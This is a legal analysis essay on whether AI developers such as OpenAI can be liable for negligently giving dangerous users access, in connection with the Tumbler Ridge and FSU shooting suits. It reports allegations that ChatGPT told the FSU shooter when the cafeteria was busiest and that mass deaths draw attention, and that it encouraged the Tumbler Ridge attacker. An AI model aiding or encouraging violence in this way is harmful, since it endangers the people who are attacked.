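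The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has written voluntary guidance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a resource for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework covers risk management in general and does not require customer checks. However, a January 2025 NIST draft on the misuse of powerful models suggests restricting access as one possible safeguard.

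| Written rule | Does it require user screening? | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own policy | Only where the developer has promised it | Whatever the developer wrote |
| SB 53 | No | A published framework, which the developer must follow |
| RAISE Act | No | A published safety plan and incident reports |
| EU code of practice | No, but vetting is a listed example | A safety framework, from developers that sign |
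| NIST guidance | No | Nothing compulsory |

These rules would give a developer only a modest defense. In the tugboat case, a federal statute on ships' radios required transmitters so that ships could call for help. Hand thought the statute had no bearing on whether a tug needed a receiver to hear weather reports. A developer can expect a similar answer if it argues that its published plan for preventing catastrophes proves it had no need to check a returning user.

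Tougher regulation might not close the gap either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside experts to test powerful models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Those tests would measure what a model can do, but they would not show whether its developer had given the wrong person access to it.

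### Does this punish the firms that go first?

A developer that launches a careful access program gives future plaintiffs evidence to use against it. If OpenAI requires a hardware key but lets one approved tester keep her access without it, a victim's lawyer will cite OpenAI's own rule. The lawyer could not make that argument against a competitor that never required a key. A cautious legal department would therefore promise less, and SB 53 strengthens that incentive by requiring developers to follow whatever they publish in their frameworks.

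Hand's decision offers part of an answer, because the owner that lost the case had left its captains to buy their own radios, while the line that supplied them did not lose. If courts treat a good program as evidence of what careful developers can do, firms without one face the greatest risk of liability, and a firm that follows its program has evidence that it took care. That firm also loses less business to competitors that save money by not screening customers.

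This does not help a firm that adopts a strict program and then makes a mistake. Courts could protect it by considering the danger the mistake created separately from whether it broke the firm's own policy. Missing one step in a program stricter than the law requires shouldn't be negligent in itself. If the tester keeps her access for a week without the right key and nobody steals her account, the lapse did not contribute to a later attack. But leaving an account open after a reviewer has called its owner a threat is careless whether or not a company policy mentions it.

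Fear of liability can also keep developers from studying their own models, and Ramakrishnan doubts that judges can fix this. He calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate. Several proposals would bring in such experts. The proposals differ mostly in what the developer gets in return.

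### Certification in exchange for protection

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would set up a commission to license private standards bodies. A developer could choose a body, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm its users caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, which means careless well beyond an ordinary mistake.

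Developers might all choose the most lenient certifying body, so Ball adds a collective penalty. If a body supervises Company B laxly and Company B then causes a disaster, the commission can cancel that body's license. Every other company the body certified also loses its protection, which gives Company A a reason to avoid lenient bodies.

Ball's main argument is that AI is a platform, like the telephone network or electricity. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company just because the swindler used a phone. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should pay for everything anyone later does with that intelligence. He also worries that randomly chosen jurors would write the first real standards for AI, based on the odd facts of whichever case came to trial.

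Comparing an AI developer to a phone company or a seller of water works well if the developer knew nothing about the user, but it is weaker for negligent entrustment. A developer may scan conversations for violent plans, send the worst to trained reviewers, and then restore access to a user it has banned. A phone company does not treat its customers' calls this way. Suing a supplier would not be absurd if it had just banned a customer for threatening to kill people and then supplied him again.

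Ball's exceptions would still allow some of those claims. If a company's investigators judged a user likely to attack and an executive restored his account without reading the file, a court might well call that reckless. Failing to connect two accounts in the same name looks more like ordinary negligence, so a certified developer would be protected from that claim.

Ball points out that roughly half of the money paid in tort cases goes to lawyers and other costs, while the federal program for vaccine injuries delivers an estimated 85 percent to victims. That is a fair criticism of lawsuits, but it supports creating a compensation fund, which his outline doesn't include. Under his outline, a victim who now collects about half of what a developer pays would collect nothing.

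He does offer milder versions. The protection could stop above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. It could also be reduced to a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court assumes the developer took reasonable care until the victim shows otherwise. He expects some developers would then decline to join.

### California tries it and backs away

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal similar to Ball's. The attorney general would approve private organizations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers.

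The committee's analysis gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. Her family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee warned that companies would have a reason not to examine the dangers, so that nobody could later show they had caused harm on purpose. Entrustment law creates the same incentive to stay ignorant, but a weaker one.

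Consumer lawyers and the California Chamber of Commerce both opposed the bill. The lawyers argued that a developer did not need immunity because it could already tell a jury that it had met a respected standard. The Chamber objected that the bill's terms were vague and that it would exclude industry from the certifying bodies.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Gebala might do so with OpenAI's records of the closed account, but it would be harder for someone suing a developer that had kept no records.

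Legislators later removed the presumption as well, according to successive versions of the bill reproduced by CalMatters. As of July 2026, the bill would have had a state commission write safety standards, including "advanced" standards covering foreseeable misuse and measures to prevent it. Those might have given juries an official benchmark for access controls, but the final text dropped the commission and the advanced standards.

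Governor Gavin Newsom signed a reduced version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls it a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for approving expert auditors, known as independent verification organizations. Developers don't have to hire an auditor. Those that do may pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

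The law changes lawsuits very little. Failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a developer liable. Having had an audit that follows one of the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the developer's model caused harm. A developer can therefore tell the jury about its audit, but the jury can still find that the developer carelessly let a banned user return. The law doesn't require auditors to look at sign-ups, so the victim's lawyer will ask whether they did.

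### Making access controls part of the product

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, takes the opposite position in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from July 2026 written for any state to adopt. The bill would treat a frontier model as a product even if its developer delivered it as a service, which would remove one of OpenAI's main arguments.

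Under the bill, a court deciding whether a model was defective would consider its developer's "authentication, authorization, rate-limiting, and usage-monitoring measures", among other things. These measures would have to be appropriate to the model's risk. The bill does not require a passport check, so the parties would still argue about how much screening a particular model needed, and that argument would probably involve Hand's comparison of costs and benefits. Following a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim.

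This would let product law reach some of the careless access decisions that Ramakrishnan thinks it may miss, but it stretches the idea of a defect. If OpenAI's staff overlooked a banned user while its model worked exactly as designed, most people would blame the staff rather than call the model defective. The bill leaves ordinary negligence claims in place, so a victim could also make the more natural argument that the staff were careless.

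Developers would have to keep records for at least six years, including logs of model behavior and incident reports. If records for the relevant period were missing, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. This would remove much of the advantage of not monitoring how customers use a model, but it would also reduce privacy and be hard to reconcile with the zero-data-retention agreements that some businesses have negotiated.

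The bill would make everyone in the supply chain whose conduct helped cause the harm jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. Suppose a tutoring company and a developer share the blame for a $4 million injury, and the tutoring company is bankrupt. The victim could collect all $4 million from the developer, whose claim against the tutoring company for that company's share would be worthless.

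A developer could not avoid this by contract. The bill would void any clause requiring a business customer to cover the developer's liability under the act, and the promise OpenAI requires from organizations in Daybreak looks like such a clause. Open-weight developers would also be more exposed to liability. They could blame a third party who altered the model, but not if they knew or should have known that publishing it would make that alteration possible.

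### Who is left with the bill?

Suppose a victim suffers $4 million in losses and the attacker has no money. The developer had a current certificate or audit but carelessly, though not recklessly, missed that the attacker was a banned user. The table assumes that the victim can prove all of this and that the carelessness helped cause her injury.

| Rule | Who bears the $4 million |
|---|---|
| Negligence law without a new statute | The developer, if the court finds that it owed her a duty |
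| Ball's full protection | The victim |
| SB 813 as introduced | The victim |
| SB 813 with the presumption | The developer, if her evidence overcomes the presumption and the court finds a duty |
| SB 813 as enacted | The developer, if the court finds a duty, though the jury may hear about the audit |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | The developer, if the court finds the model defective, with a possible claim against others in the supply chain |

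If the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, the victim would usually bear the loss under any of these rules, because even the institute's bill requires her to prove a defect. The proposals mostly disagree about ordinary carelessness. A developer with a billion users could cover a $4 million judgment by charging each of them less than half a cent, while a victim has nobody to share the loss with. That is a good reason to make careless developers pay, but it applies equally to careful ones, so a court can't use it to decide how much screening to require.

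## What could defeat the claim even if access was given carelessly?

A victim who proves that a developer carelessly gave a dangerous person access to its model can still lose. She must also show that the access caused her injury. The developer may argue that the criminal alone was responsible, or that a federal statute or the First Amendment protects the developer. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI also wants the dispute decided by courts in British Columbia, where the law is different.

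### Would a refusal have prevented the harm?

The plaintiff must show a more than 50 percent chance that she would have escaped injury if the developer had refused access. The cyclist can easily meet this standard. Without his aunt's car, the nephew would not have reached that red light at that moment, and if he had borrowed another car an hour later, he would have met different traffic. A planned attack depends much less on timing. Someone who means to shoot people at a school can spend a day looking for another chatbot and do the same harm the day after.

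OpenAI has made a similar point about the Florida State University shooting. According to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT told Ikner when the campus cafeteria was busiest and that three or more deaths usually bring national attention. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Ikner could have found the same information on the internet.

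That reply shows what he could have found elsewhere, but causation depends on whether he would have found it. The reply is persuasive about how to load a shotgun, which any manual explains, but weaker about months of conversation, which a manual can't provide. A rival chatbot might have provided that, though, so Joshi would need evidence that it would have refused the user or that he would not have tried it.

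Refusing a customer can prevent harm even if he could get a substitute elsewhere, because the refusal delays him. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) estimated that making buyers wait a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent. If K-Mart had turned Knapp away, he might have been sober before he found another rifle. But a refused ChatGPT user can open a rival's website within a minute, so he has much less time to calm down.

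### Three messages a day

According to Infobae, OpenAI said in its November motion that Van Rootselaar averaged about 30 ChatGPT messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November. None of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This suggests that she relied on ChatGPT less as the attack approached, and that it did not help her choose the target.

They do not show how the earlier conversations affected her. The province accuses OpenAI of encouraging the attack and says the chat logs and internal review records are the most important evidence (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Encouragement in the summer could still have influenced her in February.

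The two averages imply about 9,400 messages up to the day of the attack, which is close to OpenAI's count, but the province and the school district say the full history has more than 29,000. ChatGPT's replies may account for part of the difference. If OpenAI counted only what Van Rootselaar typed, its figures leave out ChatGPT's replies to her, which matter most to causation.

OpenAI could add that she would have come back again after a second ban. She had already returned once, and with a false name and a new email address she might have got past even a good matching system. The plaintiffs can answer that she used her real name, so she was not trying very hard to hide. Her falling use could help either side. Someone who sent three messages a day might have accepted a second ban, which helps the plaintiffs, but she may also have needed ChatGPT very little, which helps OpenAI.

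Causation is probably the weakest part of the entrustment claim unless the logs show real help or encouragement. For the failure-to-warn claim, the causal question is whether the police would have stopped her if OpenAI had called them.

### When only one model could have helped

Suppose instead that a developer carelessly approves a criminal for a restricted hacking model, and he uses it to shut down a hospital. OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.6-Cyber suggests that such a model will do advanced work that a general model almost never completes. If the few comparable models all have strict entry checks, he would have had no obvious alternative had the developer refused him.

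The table shows what each attacker might have done if the developer had refused him. The percentages are invented.

| After a refusal, the attacker would have | Ordinary chatbot | Restricted hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Returned under another name | 25% | 5% |
| Used another company's model | 25% | 5% |
| Used an open-weight model | 15% | 10% |
| Managed without a model | 15% | 10% |
| Failed to cause the harm | 20% | 70% |

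On these figures, the hospital patient's family could prove causation, but the ordinary chatbot's victim could not. The evidence has to cover the models available at the time of the attack, because an ability that only one company's model has in March may be in a free download by December.

The 50 percent rule also lets some harmful carelessness go unpunished. If developers carelessly served 100 attackers like the one in the first column, refusing them all would have prevented about 20 attacks. But no victim could show that the attack on her was one of the 20, so the developers would pay nothing. Some states let patients recover damages for a chance of survival lost through a doctor's carelessness, but courts have seldom extended that rule to other kinds of negligence.

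A plaintiff can argue that the manuals and the rival chatbot are irrelevant because the attacker never opened them and used this developer's model instead. If a gunman shoots a man who has just swallowed a fatal dose of poison, the gunman caused the death, even though the poison would have killed the man within the hour. The comparison works best if access to the model brought the attack forward or made it deadlier. If the same people would have died on the same day anyway, a court is likely to say that the access made no difference.

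Courts occasionally shift the burden of proof when the defendant's carelessness is the reason evidence is missing. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool with no lifeguard, and nobody saw it happen. The California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A victim could cite *Haft* against a developer that kept no record of what its model told an attacker. *Haft* would help less in Tumbler Ridge, where the messages survive.

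### Does the attacker's crime break the chain?

A developer can argue that the attacker's decision to kill was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. Under § 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime is normally a superseding cause unless the defendant should have realized he was creating an opportunity for it.

Under Section 449, which applies to entrustment cases, a third party's act does not relieve the negligent party of liability if the likelihood of that act is "the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent". This holds even if the act is a crime. Otherwise, a shop that was careless to sell a rifle to a man because he might shoot someone could escape liability when he did so.

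The California Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station had offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers chasing him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court upheld a verdict against the station because the contest had made that kind of reckless driving likely.

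A plaintiff who has proved that the developer had reason to fear violence has usually also answered the defense that the user's violence was a superseding cause. In the Florida litigation, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If OpenAI is right, an entrustment claim fails for lack of knowledge, and the court need not consider superseding cause.

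The defense can still succeed when the crime differs from the one the developer had reason to expect. Suppose reviewers ban a man for writing fraudulent emails, the developer carelessly lets him return, and he then uses the model to plan a stabbing. Readmitting him was careless because of the risk of fraud, so § 449 does not make the developer liable for the stabbing.

Other people may also have been careless. Ikner, for example, got his guns from his stepmother. A jury may divide the blame among several careless people, but one person's carelessness does not normally free another from liability. Florida also limits a defendant's ability to shift blame onto the criminal. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman shot a man in a store's parking lot. Florida's supreme court refused to let the careless businesses reduce their share of the damages by assigning part of the fault to the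 gunman.

### Section 230 and other people's posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act can end a suit early, and unlike the gun industry's immunity act, it has no exception for negligent entrustment. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a defendant must show that it runs an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information at issue, and that someone else provided that information.

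In 2016, Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend began creating profiles in Herrick's name on Grindr, a dating app for gay men. Hundreds of strangers responded to the profiles by coming to Herrick's home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about 100 times. He sued over the app's design, including its lack of features for keeping abusive users away.

The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit rejected these claims in *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019). It reasoned that the missing features mattered only because they would have made it harder for the former boyfriend to post profiles, or easier for Grindr to remove them. The claims therefore treated Grindr as the publisher of what he posted.

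Wisconsin's supreme court took a similar approach in *Daniel v. Armslist* (2019). A restraining order barred Radcliffe Haughton from having guns, but he bought a pistol from a private seller he found through Armslist, a website for gun advertisements. He killed his wife, Zina, and two other people at the spa where she worked. Zina's daughter, Yasmeen Daniel, argued that Armslist had designed the site to help buyers avoid background checks. The majority decided that her claims were really about publishing the seller's advertisement. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley dissented because she thought Daniel was suing over Armslist's own design choices.

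*Herrick* is the more worrying decision for an entrustment plaintiff. Grindr had received repeated warnings about one user and did not keep him out, which is close to what Gebala alleges about OpenAI. But the Second Circuit decided the case in a summary order that does not bind later courts, and the harm to Herrick came through profiles that someone else had written.

### Who wrote ChatGPT's answers?

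The third part of the test is hard for an AI developer to meet, because its own model writes the answers. According to the magazine Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, told The Washington Post in 2023 that the law would not be a defense when ChatGPT creates illegal content. His reading of the text carries some weight, but a court does not have to accept what a former legislator says about a law decades later.

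A developer might claim immunity on the ground that its model only rearranges what other people have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* relays law professor Eugene Volokh's answer to this "remix" argument, which is that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has already encountered. If rearranging words were enough for immunity, a newspaper columnist would qualify too. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) describes a ruling in which a court treated the data company LiveRamp as a creator of the dossiers it offered for sale, even though they described other people.

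Reason also raises the possibility that the chatbot is a separate speaker, which would make its developer a host of somebody else's words. Volokh points out that a person libeled by an immune chatbot would have nobody to sue. Someone injured by an attacker who used the chatbot could sue only the attacker. Congress had people and companies in mind when it wrote about other providers of information, and a court would probably want a much clearer reason to treat a program as one.

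The recent rulings mostly point away from immunity:

| Ruling | What the court decided | How much it helps an entrustment plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia, May 2025) | OpenAI won a defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT, on ordinary fault principles | Little, because OpenAI won without needing immunity |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Section 230 did not apply because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to advertisements | A good deal, though Meta later won on other grounds |
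| *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026) | Section 230 protected Meta from claims about how its algorithms amplified posts | Little, because other people wrote the posts |
| Starbuck's suit against Google (Delaware, July 2026) | Defamation claims over the Bard chatbot could proceed | Some, because a developer may have to answer for its model's words |

According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge in the Georgia case relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong. The *Bouck* plaintiffs overcame Section 230 but lost in June because federal securities law displaced their claims (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). The Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, called Starbuck's case "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal, 2026).

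None of these cases involved a user who attacked someone. Fortune (2025) also quotes Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, on the argument that courts will keep extending Section 230 as far as possible to protect platforms. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no such immunity, but another senator blocked it.

A developer would have its strongest case for immunity when it only passed on someone else's text. If ChatGPT searched the web and displayed a website's bomb-making instructions word for word, the website's author would have provided them. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* makes a similar distinction between delivering what users wrote and generating something new from it.

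### Can a claim about accounts avoid Section 230?

Gebala can also attack the second part of the test. She says that OpenAI should have kept Van Rootselaar out, and it could have done so without editing or removing anything published. The Ninth Circuit, the federal court that hears appeals from Corley's court, accepted a similar distinction in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). The plaintiff alleged that a modeling website knew two men were using it to find women to drug and rape, and that it failed to warn her. The court let her claim proceed because the website could have warned her without changing anything its users had posted.

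OpenAI could cite *Herrick* in its defense, since the plaintiff there also wanted the company, Grindr, to shut out a dangerous user. The better distinction is that Grindr's user harmed Herrick by publishing profiles to strangers, whereas Van Rootselaar published nothing through ChatGPT. Her messages are evidence of the danger she posed, but the claim is not that OpenAI is liable for publishing them.

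The access claim is therefore well placed to escape Section 230, both because it is about a decision to supply a service and because the model generated the answers. The Massachusetts ruling on Instagram supports the first ground, since the court let claims over harmful design features go ahead even though other people had written the posts.

### Are a chatbot's answers protected speech?

OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with ChatGPT as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The First Amendment restricts the government, but it can matter in a private lawsuit because a court's award of damages counts as government action. The US Supreme Court established this principle in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), according to FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*

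FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, worries that developers facing liability would stop their models from answering useful questions about things like teeth, cleaning chemicals and leaky roofs. That would be a real loss for users who have done nothing wrong. But FIRE concedes that a chatbot can also act as a companion or an agent, and that the First Amendment may apply differently to each function.

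A court could protect ChatGPT's answers as speech without deciding that software has rights, because users have an interest in receiving information and OpenAI's staff make choices about how the model responds. The judge in *Garcia* was not ready to call a chatbot's output speech, but no appeals court has settled the question.

Even protected speech can lead to liability. In *Weirum*, the radio station argued that the First Amendment protected its broadcasts, but California's supreme court held that the Constitution does not excuse physical injury merely because words caused it. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), however, a California appeals court rejected a negligence claim by a girl whose attackers had allegedly copied a scene in a television film. The film had not urged anyone to attack her. Ordinary factual answers to Ikner would look more like the film, while a chatbot that urged a particular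 user to carry out an attack would look more like the radio contest in *Weirum*.

### Refusing a person or refusing an answer

An entrustment plaintiff can argue that she wants OpenAI to refuse access to one dangerous person, whatever he might ask, and is not asking the court to censor anything. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's argument that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct. That argument would be stronger if her complaint were about a banned account instead of answers on how to load a gun.

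OpenAI should not be able to defeat the claim by arguing that it learned of the danger only by reading what the user wrote. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not stop courts from using a person's words as evidence of motive or intent. K-Mart's clerk could likewise have relied on a threat spoken at the counter.

Banning someone raises a harder problem because it also stops all of his lawful conversations. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social media sites, reasoning that it cut them off from far too much lawful speech. A duty to refuse users could therefore restrict more speech than a duty to refuse particular answers, even though it sounds more neutral.

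The comparison is limited because North Carolina threatened a whole class of people with prison for using nearly any major site, while entrustment liability concerns one company's decision about one user it has good reason to fear. That user can still read and write elsewhere. These differences make the rule easier to defend under the First Amendment, but the user's ability to go elsewhere also makes it harder to prove that a ban would have prevented the attack.

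### Could a state require identification?

A law that required every chatbot user to show identification would raise a separate free-speech question. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring certain pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The dissenters wanted the stricter test that courts apply when a law restricts speech because of its content.

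*Paxton* weakens the argument that compulsory identification is always unconstitutional. But the majority relied on the state's power to keep children from seeing material that is obscene to them, and treated proof of age as an ordinary part of using that power. Adults have a right to ask a chatbot about history, politics or how a pistol works. A state could not use the same power to justify making them identify themselves first, and people might avoid sensitive questions if they had to attach their names.

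An identity check limited to a hacking model would be easier to defend because the state could point to what the model does to computers, and most people could still ask questions about security without showing a passport. A negligent entrustment claim under § 390 avoids most of this dispute because it does not require anyone to collect identification.

### California or British Columbia?

OpenAI's terms of service specify California law and cap what a user can recover, but they do not bind injured strangers. If the aunt had her nephew sign a paper limiting any claim against her to $100, it would not limit the cyclist's claim, because he never signed it. Gebala is in the same position. A user's promise not to plan violence with ChatGPT doesn't reduce her rights either.

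A court must therefore choose which law applies. That is a separate question from where to hold the trial, since a judge in San Francisco can apply Canadian law. OpenAI told Corley that British Columbia's courts and jurors are "best suited" to decide the province's law and public policy, Weichel reports. The individual plaintiffs answered on November 5 that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, McIntyre reports.

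The choice could greatly affect damages. The plaintiffs also argued that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules might let some families recover little more than funeral costs. The province's statute mainly compensates relatives for financial losses, and parents usually don't depend on a child's income. California law also compensates parents for losing the child's love and companionship.

If Corley keeps the cases, she will probably use California's method for choosing between laws. She would ask whether the two laws differ, whether each place has an interest in applying its own, and which place's interests would be harmed more if the court didn't apply its law. She could choose different laws for different issues, such as the standard of care and damages.

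The plaintiffs have a useful precedent in *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), where a car crash in California killed a Mexican resident. California's supreme court refused to apply a Mexican limit on damages because Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian defendants from Mexican residents. British Columbia's limit on damages would likewise protect a California company at the expense of British Columbians, and the province is suing that company. But unlike the crash in *Hurtado*, the shooting happened outside California, in British Columbia.

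A Canadian court could almost certainly hear the case. Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026) explains that Ontario's courts may hear a copyright suit by newspapers against OpenAI, although it has no physical presence there. OpenAI had resisted being sued in Ontario, which is somewhat inconsistent with its support for a trial in British Columbia. The decision does not bind British Columbia's courts, but the argument for hearing a suit there about deaths in the province is, if anything, stronger.

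### What a Canadian court would ask

Canadian courts usually apply the law of the place where the wrong happened, so a British Columbia judge would probably apply the province's law. The most useful precedent is the Supreme Court of Canada's 2018 decision in *Rankin's Garage v. J.J.*

One night in 2006, two teenagers in a small Ontario town who had been drinking and smoking marijuana went looking for things to steal from cars. They found an unlocked car at Rankin's Garage with its keys inside. The 16-year-old, who had no license, drove off and crashed. His 15-year-old friend, known in court as J., suffered a catastrophic brain injury. A jury assigned 37 percent of the fault to the garage.

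Seven of the nine justices ruled for the garage. Karakatsanis, writing for the majority, accepted that a careless garage should expect theft. But J. also had to show that the garage should have expected a thief to drive dangerously and physically injure someone. Evidence that teenagers often stole cars in the area might have shown this, but the majority thought J. had not provided enough. The dissenters thought the jury could reasonably have found the injury foreseeable.

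A Canadian court would ask the same question about Van Rootselaar's second account, and Gebala has a better answer than J. did. The garage knew nothing about the teenagers, whereas OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's first account after she wrote about gun violence, and physical injury was the danger its reviewers considered. OpenAI's point that no message named the school is also less useful here, because *Rankin's Garage* requires foresight of the type of harm and the class of people at risk, not of the exact victim.

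Even if the harm was foreseeable, the court would also ask whether the relationship between OpenAI and the victims was close enough to justify a duty, and whether broader policy reasons weigh against one. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that people who host a private party do not normally owe a duty to someone injured by a guest who drives drunk. It contrasted them with bars, which make money from serving alcohol and can monitor how much their customers drink. OpenAI looks more like the bar because it charges for its service and monitors users for violence. But a bar usually sees its customer drink and leave, while OpenAI would argue that it did not know Van Rootselaar was back.

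Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment would be a defense to a claim under British Columbia law, though a Canadian judge could still consider freedom of expression when deciding whether to recognize a new duty. By moving the cases, OpenAI might owe the families of the dead less but lose two of its American defenses. Gebala could still recover the full cost of her future care, although Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in 1978 dollars, or more than C$450,000 today.

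She would face the same difficulty with causation. The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in *Clements v. Clements* (2012), a British Columbia case, that a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The court allowed exceptions when several careless defendants might each have caused the injury, but OpenAI argues that Van Rootselaar would have attacked the school without ChatGPT.
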